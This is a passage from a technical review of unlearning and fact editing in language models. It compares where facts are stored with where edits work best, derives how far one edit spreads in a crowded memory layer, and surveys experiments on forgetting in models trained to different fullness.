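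The two experiments differ in where the retained facts are stored. In LACUNA, facts about the retained people have their own weights, which the oracle never changes. In the experiment by Lee and colleagues, training on the retain set had used all the weights, including the columns that later received the forget set, so limiting unlearning to those columns didn't specifically protect the retained facts. This difference would explain both results, and it fits the finding that separated knowledge is easier to remove. But LACUNA doesn't test the oracle's training method on the same number of wrong weights, so we can't tell how much of the oracle's success comes from changing the right weights and how much from changing fewer weights overall.

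Lee and colleagues also judged success by the model's outputs, which can look the same whether a fact is gone or only suppressed. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) looked for that difference. They compared training only the feed-forward layers that seem to look up a subject's properties with training the components that causal tracing picks out or the whole model. To find the lookup layers for athletes, they checked where a simple classifier's accuracy at reading an athlete's sport from the running vector rose fastest.

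The main tests replaced the sports of 16 or 64 athletes in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. After training on the lookup layers, the models gave the new sport in multiple-choice questions more than 40 percentage points more often than after training on any other location. In a test of how much old knowledge could return, about 20% came back, compared with up to 63% after edits to locations chosen by causal tracing. The old sport also remained almost fully readable in the early layers after the tracing-based edits. On CounterFact, changes to the lookup layers disturbed neighbouring facts slightly less than the alternatives did.

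Guo and colleagues conclude that location matters if the method finds where the model looks up a fact, rather than where it turns the fact into an answer. Their evidence comes mostly from edits, which replace the old answer with a new one, and the advantage of targeting the lookup nearly vanished when they edited the sport of every athlete in one discipline. Their evidence also supports choosing the right layers, whereas Lee and colleagues tested the exact columns that held the facts.

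Knowing exactly where a fact is stored may not tell us where to change the model. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) planted invented facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in its own weights or in a LoRA adapter. Their storage score distinguished these two locations almost perfectly, at 0.98 on the same scale as LACUNA's precision. But unlearning worked better at the storage location for only 17 of 36 facts.

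Changing the adapter worked better for 35 of the 36 facts, wherever they were stored, so the best place to make the change did not vary at random. If half the facts were stored in each place, this alone would make the best place match the storage place for about half of them. Qian and colleagues therefore choose which weights to change by estimating how much a planned update would reduce the unwanted knowledge and how much it would harm the rest. On LACUNA, their method balanced forgetting and damage better on average than three competitors when used with either NPO or SimNPO, but several simpler selection methods did better with a form of gradient ascent.

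Boglioni and colleagues suggest that if training has to include sensitive data, developers could confine it to particular weights from the start, as selective gradient masking does. The developers would then have to know in advance what they might later need to remove.

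## Whether a fuller memory suffers more from an edit

A common argument holds that editing one fact in a model disturbs others, and does so more in a fuller model. A layer that stores more facts than it has dimensions must give them overlapping keys, so an edit to one fact also affects others. Trained models store many facts for their size, so edits should damage them. Hu and colleagues make a similar argument, calling superposition the fundamental reason that long runs of edits fail, but they never varied how many facts a model stored.

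A short calculation can test the links between load, overlap and damage. It describes an idealised layer and is only an illustration.

### How far one edit spreads

Suppose a layer stores N facts whose keys are lists of m activations, and an editor knows every key, so that the matrix C is exact. The coefficient p(i,j) is the fraction of an edit to fact i that reaches fact j. Write h_i = k_iᵀ C⁻¹ k_i for its denominator, which statisticians call the leverage of key i. If we square the coefficients for one edit and add them over all N facts, we get

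p(i,1)² + … + p(i,N)² = k_iᵀ C⁻¹ (k_1 k_1ᵀ + … + k_N k_Nᵀ) C⁻¹ k_i / h_i² = 1/h_i,

because the sum in brackets is C, which cancels one of the inverses and leaves h_i/h_i². The N leverages always add up to m. If they are all equal, each is m/N and the sum of squares is N/m. The edited fact itself contributes 1, so the squared coefficients of all the other facts add up to

N/m − 1.

We can check this with three unit vectors in a plane, 120 degrees apart. C is then 1.5 times the identity matrix, so each coefficient is the dot product of two of the vectors, −½. The squares of the two coefficients add up to ½, which is 3/2 − 1.

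When N equals m, the sum is zero, so an edit can leave every other fact unchanged. The limit is therefore the hidden width m, not the model width. When N exceeds m and the leverages are equal, any change to W_out alone that alters one fact's output also changes at least one other's.

The total then keeps rising with N, but more facts share it. The typical coefficient for any one of them is

√((N/m − 1)/(N − 1)),

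which levels off near 1/√m. For m = 6,400, the hidden width of GPT-2 XL, that is 1/80. For keys of length 1, this is also the smallest typical overlap that N directions in m dimensions can have. Garcia and colleagues use a related limit to show that, for random keys and values, no memory of their type with m features can do better than theirs by more than logarithmic factors.

The formula gives the total disturbance but not how it is divided among the other facts. Suppose a layer stores ten facts per neuron, and its keys form groups of ten identical keys, with different groups at right angles. The total is 9, and all of it comes from the nine other facts in the edited fact's group, which move by the full amount of the edit. Facts in other groups don't move. The coefficients that Hu and colleagues measured fall somewhere between this extreme and an even spread. In practice, leverage also varies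 between keys. A key in a crowded direction has low leverage, so editing its fact disturbs the others more.

### What load does to the margin

Real layers are probably well past the point where the typical coefficient levels off. Meng and colleagues estimated C for GPT-2 XL from a sample with more than 15 times as many keys as the layer's hidden width, and every token the model reads produces a key in each layer, whether or not it belongs to a fact. Storing more facts should therefore hardly change how far an edit moves a typical bystander.

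As Garcia and colleagues stored more facts in constructed layers with 512 hidden neurons, the smallest margin shrank much as their bound predicts.

Consider an edited outer-product memory with random keys, d = 1,600 and m = 6,400. By the earlier estimate, a typical fact's strongest competitor scores √(N/(md)) × √(2 ln N), while the correct object scores 1. Suppose each edit changes the margin between these two scores by 1 for the edited fact, and therefore by p for a bystander. If the signs are random, n edits typically change the bystander's margin by p√n, which equals the original margin after (margin/p)² edits. By then, about one in six such facts would have lost to that competitor. If every edit reduces the margin, it reaches zero after margin/p edits.

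| Facts stored | Typical coefficient | Typical margin | Edits to use up the margin, random signs | Same, all pushing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,800 | 0.0088 | 0.85 | 9,200 | 96 |
| 64,000 | 0.0119 | 0.63 | 2,800 | 53 |
| 320,000 | 0.0124 | 0.11 | 79 | 9 |

From the top row to the bottom row, the coefficient rises by 40% and the margin falls to about an eighth of its original value. In this model, a fuller memory is more fragile mainly because its facts have smaller margins.

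These edit counts are pessimistic because they assume that every edit involves the two objects being compared. An edit between unrelated objects would typically change the score difference between those two by only about 2/√d, or 0.05, so closing the same gap would take about 400 times as many edits. Training may also give facts larger margins than a plain sum of outer products does.

Kaplan and colleagues found indirect evidence that facts with small margins are lost first. When they taught Qwen2.5-1.5B new facts, its accuracy fell by about 13 points on old facts it had answered correctly in every test before training. Accuracy fell by about 21 points, from 64% to 43%, on facts it had answered correctly with only some of the example prompts. Small margins would produce such inconsistent answers, although inconsistency is not a measurement of margin.

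### When the new facts all push the same way

The difference between the last two columns of the table matters in practice because real updates can share a direction. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) studies a memory whose keys have a common part, as questions of the same form do. If the answers to the new facts all lie in one region of the vocabulary, each training step pushes every fact's internal vector towards that region. These pushes add up instead of cancelling, and the new answers outscore the correct answers to old facts when those lie outside the region.

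They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, on facts about invented people and tracked its recall of CounterFact facts it already knew. Recall of these old facts collapsed before the model had learned many of the new ones. It recovered as the model learned more new facts, although the training text contained none of the old ones, and then slowly declined. Palit and colleagues explain the recovery by normalisation, the rescaling of vectors inside the model. Once the model has learned the individual new facts, a large common shift obscures what distinguishes them, so further training reduces the shift.

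When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered. But the model still held most of them. Palit and colleagues removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix, and most of the lost answers came back. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Training on four times as many new facts about invented people made the collapse deeper and longer. Lack of room doesn't seem to be the cause, because the model regained the old facts when one direction was removed from each update, or when training on the new facts continued. The experiments cover only fine-tuning of one pretrained model, and a ROME edit may not produce the same common shift.

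### Changing the facts without changing the load

If fullness caused the damage, any other method of changing the same facts in the same layer should cause it too. Garcia and colleagues tested this in their small transformer, which had learned 16,384 book-author pairs. The feed-forward layer that held them had 512 hidden neurons, or one for every 32 facts. They gave up to 10% of the books a different author and trained a new layer of the same size on the complete revised list, which had the same number of facts. They then replaced the old layer with the new one without retraining anything else.

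For comparison, they edited the original layer with three standard methods, tuning each one. The score combines accuracy on changed facts, reworded questions and unchanged facts, as CounterFact's overall score does. These are the results with 1,638 facts changed.

| Method | Changed facts correct | Unchanged facts correct | Score | Perplexity on other text, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
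| New layer | 99.8% | 99.9% | 0.999 | 1.02 |
| AlphaEdit | 48.2% | 76.6% | 0.550 | 1.01 |
| MEMIT | 0.4% | 99.5% | 0.005 | 1.00 |
| ROME | 83.4% | 0.1% | 0.003 | 2.41 |

A layer of this size had room for the revised facts. An earlier version of the experiment by Dugan and colleagues had a similar result. Loss on other text was about 3% higher, and the score was twice that of the standard editors.

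The scores don't show that the methods failed in different ways. ROME wrote most of the new facts but destroyed nearly all the others, while MEMIT preserved the others by changing almost nothing. AlphaEdit wrote fewer than half of the new facts and also lost about 3,450 of the 14,746 facts that should have stayed. When only 2% of the facts were changed, AlphaEdit got 89.6% of the changed facts and 98.1% of the others right. All three methods started from the same layer with the same load, so load alone can't explain why their results differ so much.

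But besides its training method, the new layer had the advantage of using all 393,216 of its weights, whereas the standard editors changed only the 131,072 in the output matrix. If the limit for the best square matrix also holds for a rectangular one with as many weights, an output matrix of this size could store only about 7,400 facts with random activations, or about 11,000 with the proposed correction for moderate sizes. The original layer stored 16,384, probably because training had also fitted the two input matrices to the facts. An editor that changes only the output matrix may therefore lack capacity even when the layer as a whole has enough.

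The layer was probably not close to full, either. Each fact takes 14 bits, so the layer held about 0.6 bits per weight, compared with about 2 bits per parameter in well-trained language models. The experiment shows that serious damage can occur well below that rate, but it doesn't show what would happen near the limit.

In a second version, Garcia and colleagues used a constructed layer with 1,024 hidden neurons, which reduced the number of facts per neuron from 32 to 16. When 10% of the facts were changed, the best standard editor scored 0.847 in this layer and 0.550 in the trained one. Having fewer facts per neuron may explain the higher score, but constructed layers store facts less efficiently than trained ones, so the wider layer may have been just as close to its capacity.

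Replacing a layer in a real language model would be much harder. The test used one transformer layer, one relation and single-token book titles, and Garcia and colleagues had the full list of facts. Nobody has such a list for a model trained on ordinary text, and a real layer also does more than store facts.

### Experiments that vary how full a model is

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) ran the closest direct test of load in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained small models on text for different lengths of time, then fine-tuned them on something new. To limit forgetting, they penalised changes in the model's predictions on earlier text.

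Marek and colleagues trained two of their models, each with 6 million parameters, on a mix of English and Spanish. One saw 20 tokens per parameter and the other 17,000. At the usual 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model of this size can store at most about 3 megabytes, while the longer training run contained 100 billion tokens. When they fine-tuned both models on Spanish, the briefly trained one improved without getting worse at English, but the other could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

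The same pattern appeared across other training lengths and model sizes. At a fixed size, models pretrained for longer forgot more. Among models of different sizes that predicted the original text equally well, the larger ones forgot less. With a strong penalty, small or long-trained models often failed to reach the target on the new language. In a similar experiment with mathematical text, however, adding the penalty reduced forgetting much more than increasing the model's size did.

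This is good evidence that a nearly full model must lose old information to store new information, whatever the update rule. It is weaker evidence about edits, because Marek and colleagues measured how well the models predicted text rather than how many facts they lost. Learning more Spanish also adds information, whereas replacing one capital city with another in a stored fact adds almost none. Longer pretraining may also change more than how full a model is. In another of their experiments, models with the same pretraining loss forgot different amounts depending on their pretraining learning rate.

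Marek and colleagues point out that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, far more than the 7 to 20 that make the best use of a fixed amount of training compute. Such models may well be close to full, but we can't tell from the number of tokens alone how much information they stored.

No published experiment seems to vary only the number of facts in a memory and then measure the damage from the same targeted edits. Kaplan and colleagues varied how many new facts they added, but not how many the model already held. Hu and colleagues compared models of different sizes, but didn't know how full each one was.

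Researchers could easily run a small version with invented facts. They would train layers of one size on 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 facts, with equally crowded keys, and make the same edits in each. They would record every fact's margin before the edits and count the facts lost afterwards. If the calculation here is right, the fuller layers should lose more facts, but facts with equal margins and equal overlap with the edited keys should be lost about equally often in every layer.
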